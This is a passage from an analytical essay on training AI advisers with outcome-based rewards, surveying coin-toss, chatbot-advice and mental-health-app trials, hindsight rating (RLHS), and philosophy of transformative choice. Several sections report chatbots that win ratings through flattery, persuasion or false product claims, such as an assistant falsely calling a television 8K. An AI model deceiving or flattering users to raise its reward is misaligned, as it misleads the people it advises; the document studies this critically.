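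The result also covers only six months. Someone who has left a job might still be feeling relieved, or might not yet have found the better position that would make the risk worthwhile. Levitt says it would now be difficult to get reliable answers from his participants, because they can read about the experiment's purpose and results.

### Whether advisers should randomise

Levitt's participants knowingly agreed to take part in an experiment and knew that the advice came from a coin. He hid the study's purpose so that they wouldn't adjust their answers to suit his theory, and told them only that they would help researchers understand decision-making. People who already seemed nearly certain saw a message to that effect and could leave before the toss.

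When the interviewer asked whether he had told people to divorce, Levitt replied that he had also told people not to, and that this could be just as bad. This defence is reasonable while nobody knows which choice is better, but it weakens once the first results arrive. An adviser who believes that leaving adds two points of happiness can't easily justify telling half of the next group to stay. Yet the estimates for particular decisions are so uncertain that only further experiments could settle them.

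The defence also leaves out other people affected by the decision. A spouse or child has a large stake in a divorce, but Levitt asked only the person tossing the coin for consent and, apart from the friends' reports, measured only that person's happiness. A policy could therefore score well even if it made one partner happier and the other miserable. The calculation also assumes that one participant's choice doesn't affect another's outcome. That is plausible for a few thousand people scattered across the world, but if a popular adviser persuaded a large share of a town's shop managers to quit in the same month, they would compete for the same jobs.

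Participants were free to ignore the coin, unlike the decision makers in a decision market, who have to obey the lottery for the scores to work. This freedom made the experiment much easier to justify, but it also meant that few people changed course, which made the estimates imprecise. If an ordinary adviser told clients that a recommendation was random, they would mostly disregard it, so the experiment would need an enormous number of them. Keeping the randomness secret would move more people, but it would deceive them about why they had been told to leave a job or a marriage.

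## Personal advice from a chatbot, judged by later well-being

A chatbot can advise thousands of people in a week, so researchers can test its advice on a large sample. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used language models. The chatbot chose what to recommend, whereas a coin made that choice in Levitt's experiment. The researchers randomized only the kind of conversation each person had.

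### Advice on a problem, or a chat about hobbies

Participants picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their lives. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. In eight groups, the chatbot gave advice on a problem in the chosen area. These groups covered every combination of three differences in the chatbot's instructions: whether they stressed safe practice, whether they asked for specific steps or general guidance, and whether they included the person's background and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, about 250 people, talked about a hobby or interest instead.

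About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later, with no sign that some groups dropped out more than others. Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

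Nobody checked these reports, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that when money was at stake, neither AI nor human advice changed how people split a possible £97 prize with a charity.

The chatbot was also safer than an ordinary one. A second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without these rewrites, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

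### Turning 90 answers into one score

The researchers measured the effect on people's lives with a *well-being score*, calculated from each person's own answers about mood, satisfaction and health. Participants answered 90 questionnaire items before the talk, straight after it and at follow-up. The topics included depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life.

People who answer one such item cheerfully tend to answer many others cheerfully too. Factor analysis finds this shared pattern and weights each item by how closely it follows the pattern. A person's score is the weighted sum of their answers. Luettgau and colleagues calculated the weights from the first set of answers and kept them fixed, so any later change in someone's score came from a change in their answers.

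The scores correlated at 0.89 or higher between sessions, so the typical change in one person's score was about a third of the typical difference between two people. The scores were much more stable than answers to the happiness question in the coin-toss study, though the surveys in that study were further apart. More stable scores let researchers detect smaller effects.

Immediately after the conversation, the well-being of people who had received personal advice was about 0.09 standard deviations lower than that of the hobby group, after accounting for starting scores. By follow-up, there was no detectable difference (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). A developer who measured well-being only on the first day would have rated the advice lower, though the early gap may only reflect how unpleasant it is to spend 20 minutes on a problem.

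The follow-up result is fairly strong evidence that personal advice had no broad benefit over a chat about hobbies. It could still have missed a narrow one. The shared pattern accounts for only 27.3% of the variation in people's answers. Suppose advice about a difficult boss improves four of the 90 answers by half a standard deviation each and leaves the rest alone. If all items had equal weight, the average of the 90 would have a standard deviation of about 0.53, so the overall score would rise by

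(4 × 0.5 / 90) / 0.53 ≈ 0.04

That is at the very top of the interval, even if everyone in the advice groups benefited this much.

The study also had no comparison group that went without a conversation. Luettgau and colleagues say that scores had returned to roughly their starting level by follow-up, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had much effect. But if well-being was falling across the country that month, both could have helped a little.

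Of the three settings, only giving the chatbot personal details made a difference. People whose chatbot had these details were more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%) and scored 0.05 higher at follow-up. A company could use this kind of comparison to reward one version of an adviser over another, as the coin-toss section suggested. But the version with personal details improved well-being no more than talking about hobbies did.

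### A benefit that the hobby group shared

At follow-up, the researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Among people who had received personal advice, those who said they followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. Without a control group, this difference would look like a large benefit from good advice.

The gap between followers and non-followers was 0.98 points in the hobby group and 1.00 for personal advice. The estimated difference between the two gaps was close to zero (interval −0.22 to 0.25). An outcome reward based on this question would therefore have credited advice about health, careers and relationships with a benefit that people also reported from hobby suggestions.

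The question's wording is part of the problem, since people who followed no advice can hardly say that following it helped. But the 90-item score has the same weakness when used to compare people who followed advice with those who didn't. At follow-up, those who had followed personal advice had gained 0.11 more than those who hadn't, and in the hobby group the gap was 0.17. The random control group fixes this by showing how much of the gap would be there anyway, which a longer questionnaire can't do.

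Luettgau and colleagues offer several explanations. Following almost any sensible suggestion may be good for people. People who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to act on the advice and to feel better. Or people who like to report following advice may also like to report improvement.

A decline in well-being after advice can be misleading too. Between the first session and follow-up, about 6–8% of participants, depending on the measure, moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse. The rates were much the same in the hobby group, so a news report about only those people might have wrongly blamed the chatbot's advice.

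A benefit that people get from following any advice can affect training, because answers differ in how many people they persuade. Training compares answers with one another, so the benefit would cancel out only if people followed every answer equally often. Suppose two versions of an adviser are equally useful, but 80% of people follow the first and 70% follow the second. If everyone who follows advice rates it one point higher, the first version's average rating will be 0.1 points higher, and training will favor it for being persuasive. In an exploratory analysis of the trial, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them, so flattery is one way a model might raise its ratings.

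### When people prefer the advice that serves them worse

Longer trials have studied flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to either a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others, felt better after using it and were more inclined to act on what it said.

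By the end, however, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent no less time with others. The gap is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. But a developer would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot if training on ratings and the neutral one if training on social satisfaction. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

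*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar conflict. Participants rated sycophantic advice higher in quality and trusted it more, but it left them less willing to repair a quarrel. The other person in the quarrel also has a stake in the advice but doesn't rate it.

Ratings can also rise simply because people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They rated it more useful and more competent as the days went by, whether or not it knew anything about them.

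Ratings can fall with time too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make it warmer or cooler, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had fallen to four points. Developers usually collect ratings from single conversations, when the lead is greatest.

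The warm versions also improved people's mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a conversation. After a month, they had no detectable effect on emotional health, which was scored from questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way.

### Trials that found a lasting benefit

The most favorable result comes from a trial of Mindsurf, a mental health app. Its AI agent uses cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what improves their mood. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress and gave a random half of them the app. The others had to wait six months for it.

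The researchers combined scales for depression, anxiety, stress and well-being into one index. Over six months, access to the app raised this index by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was about 0.30 after one and two months and 0.25 after six. Half of the women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it. Women with the app also missed about 0.08 fewer days of work a week.

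The women knew whether they had the app, and those who did may have felt obliged to report good results. To test this, the researchers told a random subset what they expected to find, and this did not make the effects larger. That makes polite answers a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show whether the AI agent, the exercises or simply having some support was responsible.

A reward based on app use would not have reflected most of this benefit. In the first week 82% of the women used the app. By week 26 only 10% did, yet much of the benefit remained. Giving some of them six months of access instead of three raised use by 39% but had no further effect on their mental health. The women had apparently learned habits they could keep up without the app.

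In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues tested another app, Flourish, on 486 American students for six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive moods and less loneliness than those on a waiting list, but there was no detectable change in depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

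| Trial | People | Compared with | Last measured | Difference in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK adults | A chat about hobbies | 2–3 weeks | None detected (−0.02) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | US adults | A neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Social satisfaction lower by 0.20 |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | A cooler chatbot | 4 weeks | None detected in emotional health (0.00) |
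| Cachia and colleagues | US students | A waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive mood higher by 0.33 |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Distressed Mexican women | A waiting list | 6 months | Mental health index higher by 0.25 |

The differences are all in standard deviations, but they are based on different scores. Both trials with clear gains compared an app with a waiting list, while the other three compared one conversation with another. This difference alone could produce opposite results. Suppose any friendly conversation raises well-being by 0.2 standard deviations and good advice adds nothing. A trial with a waiting list would find a benefit of 0.2, and a trial whose control group chatted about hobbies would find none. Both results would be correct, but only the second would measure the effect of the advice.

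In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who spent a month discussing emotional matters with a chatbot ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than another group who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm and the political ones some good, although the researchers did not assign people to the one-talk group at random.

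Who took part matters because people in distress have more room to improve. The Mexican women all had symptoms that the app was designed to treat, while many of the British adults discussed everyday problems. The women also spent an average of 242 minutes with the app, about twelve times as long as the British adults' single conversation. Since the two trials differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference mattered most.

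The verdict from a single trial can depend on the measure. Flourish would earn a good reward if its developers used students' positive moods and almost none if they used depression scores. Neither choice is wrong, but few of these students were depressed to begin with, so the app had little depression to relieve.

The right *horizon* depends on the advice. Three weeks may be enough to find out whether a new bedtime helps, but the shop manager might follow a chatbot's suggestion to look for another job and still be waiting for interviews when the follow-up survey arrives.

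### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people, or a model that imitates them, rate answers as soon as they read them. To rate advice this way, the rater has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and none of those on offer is 8K. A chatbot that admits this disappoints the shopper, while one that falsely says the first television is 8K gets a good rating because the shopper hasn't unpacked it yet.

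*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulated outcome. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and chooses one of three products or none. A language model simulating the outcome then reports what happened, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed. The shopper then compares the conversation with another one and says which was better, and that preference becomes the training signal. Llama-3.1-70B played both the shopper and the simulator. The researchers also used the method for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

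The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 real people, who rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their needs. They also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when an $800 product would have met their needs scored 0.8.

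| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguish the two chatbots, although customers of the first would on average have done better to buy nothing.

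Liang and colleagues argue that this can help even if the simulator is inaccurate. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by raising false hopes. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of suiting the shopper, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, the purchase seems to the shopper to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the simulator wrongly puts the chance at 40%, it still values the purchase at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Buying nothing is worth 0, so the chatbot earns more reward by honestly advising against the purchase.

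But a simulator that estimated the chance at 60% would give the purchase a value of 0.2, so training would favor the sales pitch. The method removes the reward for misleading the rater, but it doesn't correct the simulator's own mistakes.

The facts in these experiments were simple because the researchers had fixed each product's features in a table. There is no such table for the shop manager's next job. A simulator would have to predict the new employer, the new colleagues and how the manager would feel about them, so its simulated consequences would be forecasts. Even specialists' forecasts can be very inaccurate. Before seeing the Mindsurf results, experts predicted that the app would improve mental health by 0.12 standard deviations after eight weeks, but the measured effect at two months was about 0.30. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more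 elaborate simulations.

Real hindsight is also limited, because someone who has followed advice about a marriage can't see how things would have gone without it, whereas the owner of a television can see whether the screen is 8K. The people in Luettgau's trial had lived with the consequences for two or three weeks when they said whether the advice had made them feel better, and their answers still didn't differ between personal advice and hobby suggestions.

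Trials could at least help test the simulators. A simulator might predict each participant's well-being score three weeks after the talk, and the follow-up survey would resolve those predictions. But the predictions could score well just because cheerful people usually stay cheerful. To show that it can predict the effect of advice, a simulator would have to predict the differences between randomly assigned groups, and a trial of 2,302 people yields only a handful of those differences.

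## Having a child: when the outcome changes the person who judges it

Suppose the shop manager asks an adviser whether to have a child, and the adviser recommends it. Five years later the manager has a four-year-old and honestly rates life at 8 out of 10 in a follow-up survey. The survey has recorded the outcome, but having the child has changed what the manager wants, so the high rating may show only that following the advice turned the manager into someone who approves of it.

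### Why neither the earlier nor the later person is a neutral judge

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. A rational chooser gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. For most prospective parents, the value of having a child depends mainly on what being a parent would be like for them.

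Paul compares people who have never had a child to the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Before then, she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Paul argues that people likewise can't know what it is like to have a child until they have one, so they can't put even a rough value on it. Looking after a niece is too different to help. Cautious rules don't help either, because choosing the option with the least bad worst case requires knowing how bad each worst case would be.

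The argument covers only choices based on what parenthood would be like. In *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting*, Paul and Healy (2013) accept that someone could rationally have a child solely to pass on their DNA, or decide against it solely because the world has too many people.

So far this is a problem for the person choosing, and time solves it, because the parent of a four-year-old knows what having a child is like. If this were the only problem, researchers could use a survey to grade the advice, much as they would grade a restaurant recommendation.

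The lasting difficulty is that having a child can also replace a parent's core preferences. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019), Paul asks whether to count the preferences of the person choosing, which parenthood may replace, or those of the parent they would become, which parenthood would have produced. Paul compares this to a lobotomy. Even if every patient were content afterwards, that would be no reason to have one. Unlike having a child, a lobotomy damages a person's judgement, so the comparison shows only that later approval isn't enough by itself to justify a choice.

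### Two choices that both score 8

In the simplest case, each choice produces a person who prefers it.

| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the person who had a child | 8 | 4 |
| Rated by the person who didn't | 4 | 8 |

The score on a follow-up survey is 8 whichever option the adviser recommended. If a developer used that score as an outcome reward, both recommendations would receive the same reward, and the model would learn nothing about which to give.

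Asking people how much better their life is than it would have been otherwise makes the problem worse. Each person reports a gain of four points, so training favors whichever recommendation is easier to persuade people to follow, as it could with the chatbots. A small difference in the ratings could also have a large effect. If parents averaged 8.2, training would push the model to recommend having a child to everyone, including people who now rate life as a parent at 4.

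Policymakers face the same problem with *nudges*, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. A common test is whether a nudge makes people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that people might be content with either of two results, or that the nudge might shape their later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer for life-changing choices.

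Asking people before the choice as well as after it does not always solve the problem. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes someone deciding whether to adopt, who values life as a parent at 128 and life without a child at 120. After adopting, they value the two lives at 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood both times, so the advice to adopt passes both checks. But they now have a life they value at 12, when without the child they would have had one they valued at 120, with only slight regret.

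This advice would look good if judged by people's answers to "Are you glad you did it?" and bad if judged by their answers to "How good is your life?" The second judgment assumes that a score of 12 means the same to a person after adopting as it did before.

### Coming to like what you have

People often adjust their wishes to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named a 1983 book, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call wishes formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

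The economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by satisfaction alone, citing a survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of widowers but under 3% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who did not complain until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. If advice were judged by satisfaction alone, telling these women to accept their situation would have counted as good advice.

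Parents can't undo their choice, so some of their satisfaction may come from making the best of it. Paul and Healy add that a parent may be unable to imagine life without the child, which makes any comparison with that life unreliable. But a parent's new preferences could also come from discovering something valuable. Elster suggested telling these explanations apart by checking whether the preference reverses when the lost option becomes available again. People without children can sometimes take this test, because they may still be able to have a child, but parents can't take it.

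People can later be satisfied with advice that was plainly bad. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. Whichever she does, she will love the child she has and prefer that child to any other. An adviser who told her not to wait could therefore expect her to be glad of the advice.

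### Relying on what other parents report

One reply to Paul is that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Most people have never been tortured, for example, but they know to avoid it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair that gives visitors an experience they have almost certainly never had. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all of them say they greatly valued it. A new visitor has excellent reason to step inside, although she has no idea what will happen there.

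Parents disagree far more than the funfair's customers do, but a chooser can allow for that. In Pettigrew's simplified example, 10% of parents value the experience at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no other information should expect

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If life without a child counts as zero, having one is the worse choice on these figures, even though 70% of parents value the experience positively. An adviser trained to maximise the share of satisfied clients would recommend having a child.

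The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that such averages may not apply to the person asking. Adoptive parents, single parents and parents with family nearby may have quite different experiences, and the person often can't rule out belonging to a group that differs from the average. The warning is fair, but as Pettigrew points out, a doctor faces the same difficulty with a treatment that works for 98% of patients. Better data would reduce the difficulty in both cases.

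Paul objects that relying on statistics makes a person's feelings irrelevant. Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, and it would seem bizarre for her to give up the idea just because other parents report low satisfaction. Pettigrew answers that Sally would use the statistics as evidence about her own future values, not as a substitute for them.

That answer is a good reply to the claim that nobody can predict how they will value parenthood, but it doesn't show which person's values should count. The Mystery Closet is an easy case partly because its customers seem to come out with the same tastes they went in with.

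### What surveys of parents have found

Findings about parents' well-being depend on what researchers measure. In the studies up to 2013 that Paul reviews, parents seem to have higher highs and lower lows than other people. On many measures, parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives, while people who never had children are about as satisfied as parents whose children have left home. In analyses of survey data, the sociologist Robin Simon and a colleague found no group of parents, whatever their income, sex or marital status, with better emotional well-being than non-parents.

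Studies of momentary mood also have mixed results. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2004) had about 900 working women in Texas reconstruct the previous day. The women reported enjoying childcare less than cooking or watching television. But the study compared activities within a day, so it can't show whether the mothers would have been happier without children.

In a more favorable 2013 study by Katherine Nelson and colleagues, parents, especially fathers, reported more happiness, positive emotion and meaning in life than non-parents. Paul notes that the gain in life satisfaction appeared for fathers but not for mothers.

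An adviser rewarded for clients' satisfaction while their children live at home might therefore learn to advise against having children, while one rewarded for clients' sense of meaning might learn to recommend it. Paul calls the evidence mixed and controversial. Most of it also compares people who had children with people who didn't, so it has the same weakness as comparisons between people who quit their jobs and people who stayed. Chance partly determines who becomes a parent after fertility treatment, so a study that used this could give a fairer estimate of parenthood's effect on each measure, but it wouldn't establish which measure should count.

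### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt, partly because he expected that adopting would change his values. He proposes that people should choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a committee chooses for its members. Each self rates the whole life, and the chooser takes a weighted average of the ratings. The present self sets the weights, but usually has to give some weight to every self that the choice affects.

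In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone values life without a child at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If they adopt, they will come to value life as a parent at 128. If they don't, their values will stay the same. Giving the present self three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter, parenthood is worth

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

against 12 for remaining without a child, so this person should adopt despite preferring not to. The result depends heavily on the 128. With these numbers, adopting wins whenever the future parent gets more than one-thirtieth of the weight. If the future parent valued the life at 20 instead, the total would be 11, and adopting would lose.

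The same method can break the tie between the two 8s. Suppose the manager currently rates life with a child at 4 and life without one at 8, and let w be the weight given to the future self. Life with a child is then worth

4(1 − w) + 8w = 4 + 4w

which is less than 8 unless the future self gets all the weight. The manager should therefore not have a child, while someone who currently has the opposite ratings should. When the two future selves would be equally pleased, the present self decides, which is also why Deborah should wait.

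According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that it assumes different selves' ratings are on the same scale. The scale matters more for grading advice, since the difference between 20 and 128 reverses the recommendation, and a parent who says "I love this life more than anything" hasn't given either number. Even with a shared scale, Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom over the weights, so an adviser could calculate the answer correctly using weights that the client would reject.

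### Choosing to find out who one becomes

In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul proposes treating the decision as a choice about which future self to discover. People who choose parenthood this way want to find out who they will become, and accept that it may bring suffering as well as joy. People who decline choose to remain who they are, even if they would have been happier as parents. This approach is attractive because it relies on a preference people already have, so they don't need to know what parenthood is like or adopt the values of someone who doesn't exist yet.

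But curiosity seems a weak reason for such a large commitment. Kauppinen argues in *What's So Great About Experience?* that much more important values are at stake than finding out what an outcome is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that discovery can't be the only basis for the choice, because that would leave out the person's existing identity and moral reasons. Those reasons include the child's interests, which none of the ratings above measure.

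Paul's proposal also leaves almost no way to judge advice by its outcome, because nearly everyone who has a child in order to discover a new life will discover one, whether or not they are happy. A reviewer could still check whether the adviser explained that the client's values might change, but could do that on the day of the conversation, without waiting to see how things turned out.

### How the theory of welfare changes the grade

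Suppose the manager's average daily mood is 6 out of 10 with a child and would have been 7 without one. The manager gave up the second shop they had wanted to open, but now cares most about raising the child and is doing it well. Philosophers usually group theories of what makes a life go well into three kinds, and the verdict on the advice to have a child depends on which kind is used.

| What makes a life go well | Grade for the advice |
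|---|---|
| Pleasure | Bad, because average mood is lower |
| Getting what one wants | Bad by the manager's earlier desires, good by the present ones |
| Objective goods, such as love and achievement, whether or not one wants them | Depends on whether bringing up the child is worth more than the second shop |

Only the theory based on desires has to choose between the earlier and later manager's desires. If only pleasure matters, the answer depends on how the manager feels from day to day, whichever life the manager prefers. A list of objective goods also avoids the problem, which is one reason Nussbaum judged lives by what people are able to do and be rather than by how satisfied they are. But the survey can't show that a one-point difference in mood outweighs a child's love, as the pleasure theory may require, or determine which goods belong on the list.

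### The parts of the advice that time can grade

Many of a prospective parent's questions are about ordinary facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that people can know beforehand that parenthood usually leaves them with less money and sleep, and that many of them already know what being short of both is like. An adviser could give the manager a 70% chance of earning less in three years than today, a 40% chance of sleeping under six hours a night in the first year, and a 10% chance of a lasting health problem from the birth. Payslips, a sleep tracker and medical records would resolve all three forecasts, and the adviser would get a Brier score for each. Scores from enough clients could train a model to make such forecasts well, but they wouldn't show how much of a fall in income the child caused.

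Changes in values can resolve too. The adviser could forecast that the manager, who now rates life with a child at 4 and life without one at 8, will rate life at 10 after five years as a parent, or will stay at 8 without a child. On Pettigrew's method, having a child is then the better choice if

4(1 − w) + 10w > 8

which means giving the future parent more than two-thirds of the weight. A survey in five years can show whether the 10 was a good forecast. It can't show whether two-thirds was too much weight to give a person who didn't yet exist, so the manager has to decide that before taking the advice, and a developer who trains an adviser on the survey has already decided it for every client.

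## How much of forecasting and advice outcome rewards could reach

Some questions in the eight cases resolve overnight and others never do, but the cases don't show how common each kind is. The *reach* of outcome rewards is the share of useful questions and advice for which a developer could compute such a reward in time to use it. Usage data and the results of the cases allow a rough estimate, although several of the numbers have to be guesses.

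### What people ask chatbots

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of one million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In roughly 6% of those, the user asked what to do in their own life, such as whether to take a job. Of these guidance conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

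Anthropic's earlier *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported that 2.9% of conversations were emotionally motivated. That category includes companionship and leaves out much practical guidance, so the two figures don't show that advice-seeking doubled.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. It classed 49% as "Asking", which covers any request for information or advice. That is far too high as an estimate of advice alone, because it includes questions such as who was president after Lincoln. By topic, 29% of messages sought practical guidance, but more than a third of those were requests for tutoring or teaching. General how-to advice made up 8.5% of all messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. People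 sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% is roughly 50 million a day.

These counts leave out a lot of advice. Anthropic's definition of personal guidance covers the shop manager's question about leaving a job, but not the question about cutting prices or an official's question about what a new tax would do. Chatterji and colleagues cover some advice at work, classing 10.6% of work-related messages as making decisions and solving problems. But their sample excludes the Business, Enterprise and Education plans, and they have no separate category for policy advice.

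Both companies also lack a category for forecasts, so their data don't show how often people ask what will happen. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes a Stanford researcher who says no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports.

### What the companies see afterwards

An outcome reward for advice requires someone to learn what the user did next and how it went. The usage studies from Anthropic and OpenAI don't match individual answers with later results. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show how people acted on its guidance or whether Claude changed anyone's mind. About 22% of people also mentioned turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources, so the chatbot might have contributed little to a good result.

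The companies measure what they can see in the conversation. Chatterji and colleagues judged satisfaction from the user's next message, if there was one. By July 2025, satisfied replies were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones. Anthropic found that people seeking support usually sounded slightly more positive by the end of a conversation, but had no data on whether this lasted. Both measures are substitutes for outcomes, taken so early that the user has rarely had time to act.

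People sometimes come back and say what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Some users had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distortion. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general.

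People who return are also a poor sample. Suppose advice works for 70% of users, and that 2% of those it helps and 6% of those it fails come back to report the result. The share of successes among the reports is then

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.06) ≈ 44%

and a developer who trusted the reports would think that the advice usually failed.

Asking a random sample of users would be better, and Anthropic has begun to build the tools for this. It has an interviewing program, run by Claude, that asks people what they do with Claude's answers. In its June 2026 economic report, Anthropic (2026) said it had previously been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and described a survey launched that April. The privacy notice for the interviews says Anthropic may combine people's answers with summaries of their Claude use, and may compare one person's answers across several studies.

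Privacy makes it harder to track the outcomes of advice. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each usage study draws a new random sample from its own period, which helps prevent anyone from identifying a user by combining studies. Tracking outcomes would instead require linking a person's conversation to what happens to them later. A company could do this with volunteers, but they may differ from other users.

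### What outcomes can grade

The table sorts requests by what their outcomes could grade. An outcome can grade *one answer* if it gives that answer a meaningful score, even a noisy one. It can grade *only a policy* if a developer has to compare average results across many people who received different kinds of advice.

| Kind of request | Typical horizon | Main reason for failure | What outcomes can grade |
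|---|---|---|---|
| Public event in the near future | A day to three months | No answer found, or the wording fails | One answer |
| Conditional forecast | Weeks to years | The condition never occurs | One answer, if the condition occurs |
| Nuclear weapons or borders in 25 years | Up to 25 years | The wait, and too few separate events | One answer, but too late for training |
| Human extinction by 2100 | Decades | Nobody is left to score a yes | Neither |
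| How to fix a leaking tap | Minutes to days | The user doesn't report back | One answer |
| Whether to cut a shop's prices | Weeks to months | Sales at the other price stay unseen | Only a policy |
| Everyday health or relationship advice | Weeks to months | People may feel better whatever they are told | Only a policy |
| Whether to leave a job or a partner | Six months or more | The other life stays unseen | Only a policy |
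| Whether a country should adopt a new tax | Years | One country makes one choice | Usually neither |
| Whether to have a child | Years, with no natural end | The choice changes the person who judges it | Neither, apart from facts such as income |

Many requests belong in more than one row. Advice to leave a job, for example, may include forecasts that can be graded against outcomes. A city could also try a new parking charge on randomly chosen streets, which would give a policy question hundreds of outcomes instead of one.

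### An estimate for 1,000 requests

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 useful requests, of which 200 ask for a forecast and 800 for advice, including advice at work. This mix is an assumption, since the usage studies don't count forecasts. Suppose also that an outcome must arrive within six months to be useful for training.

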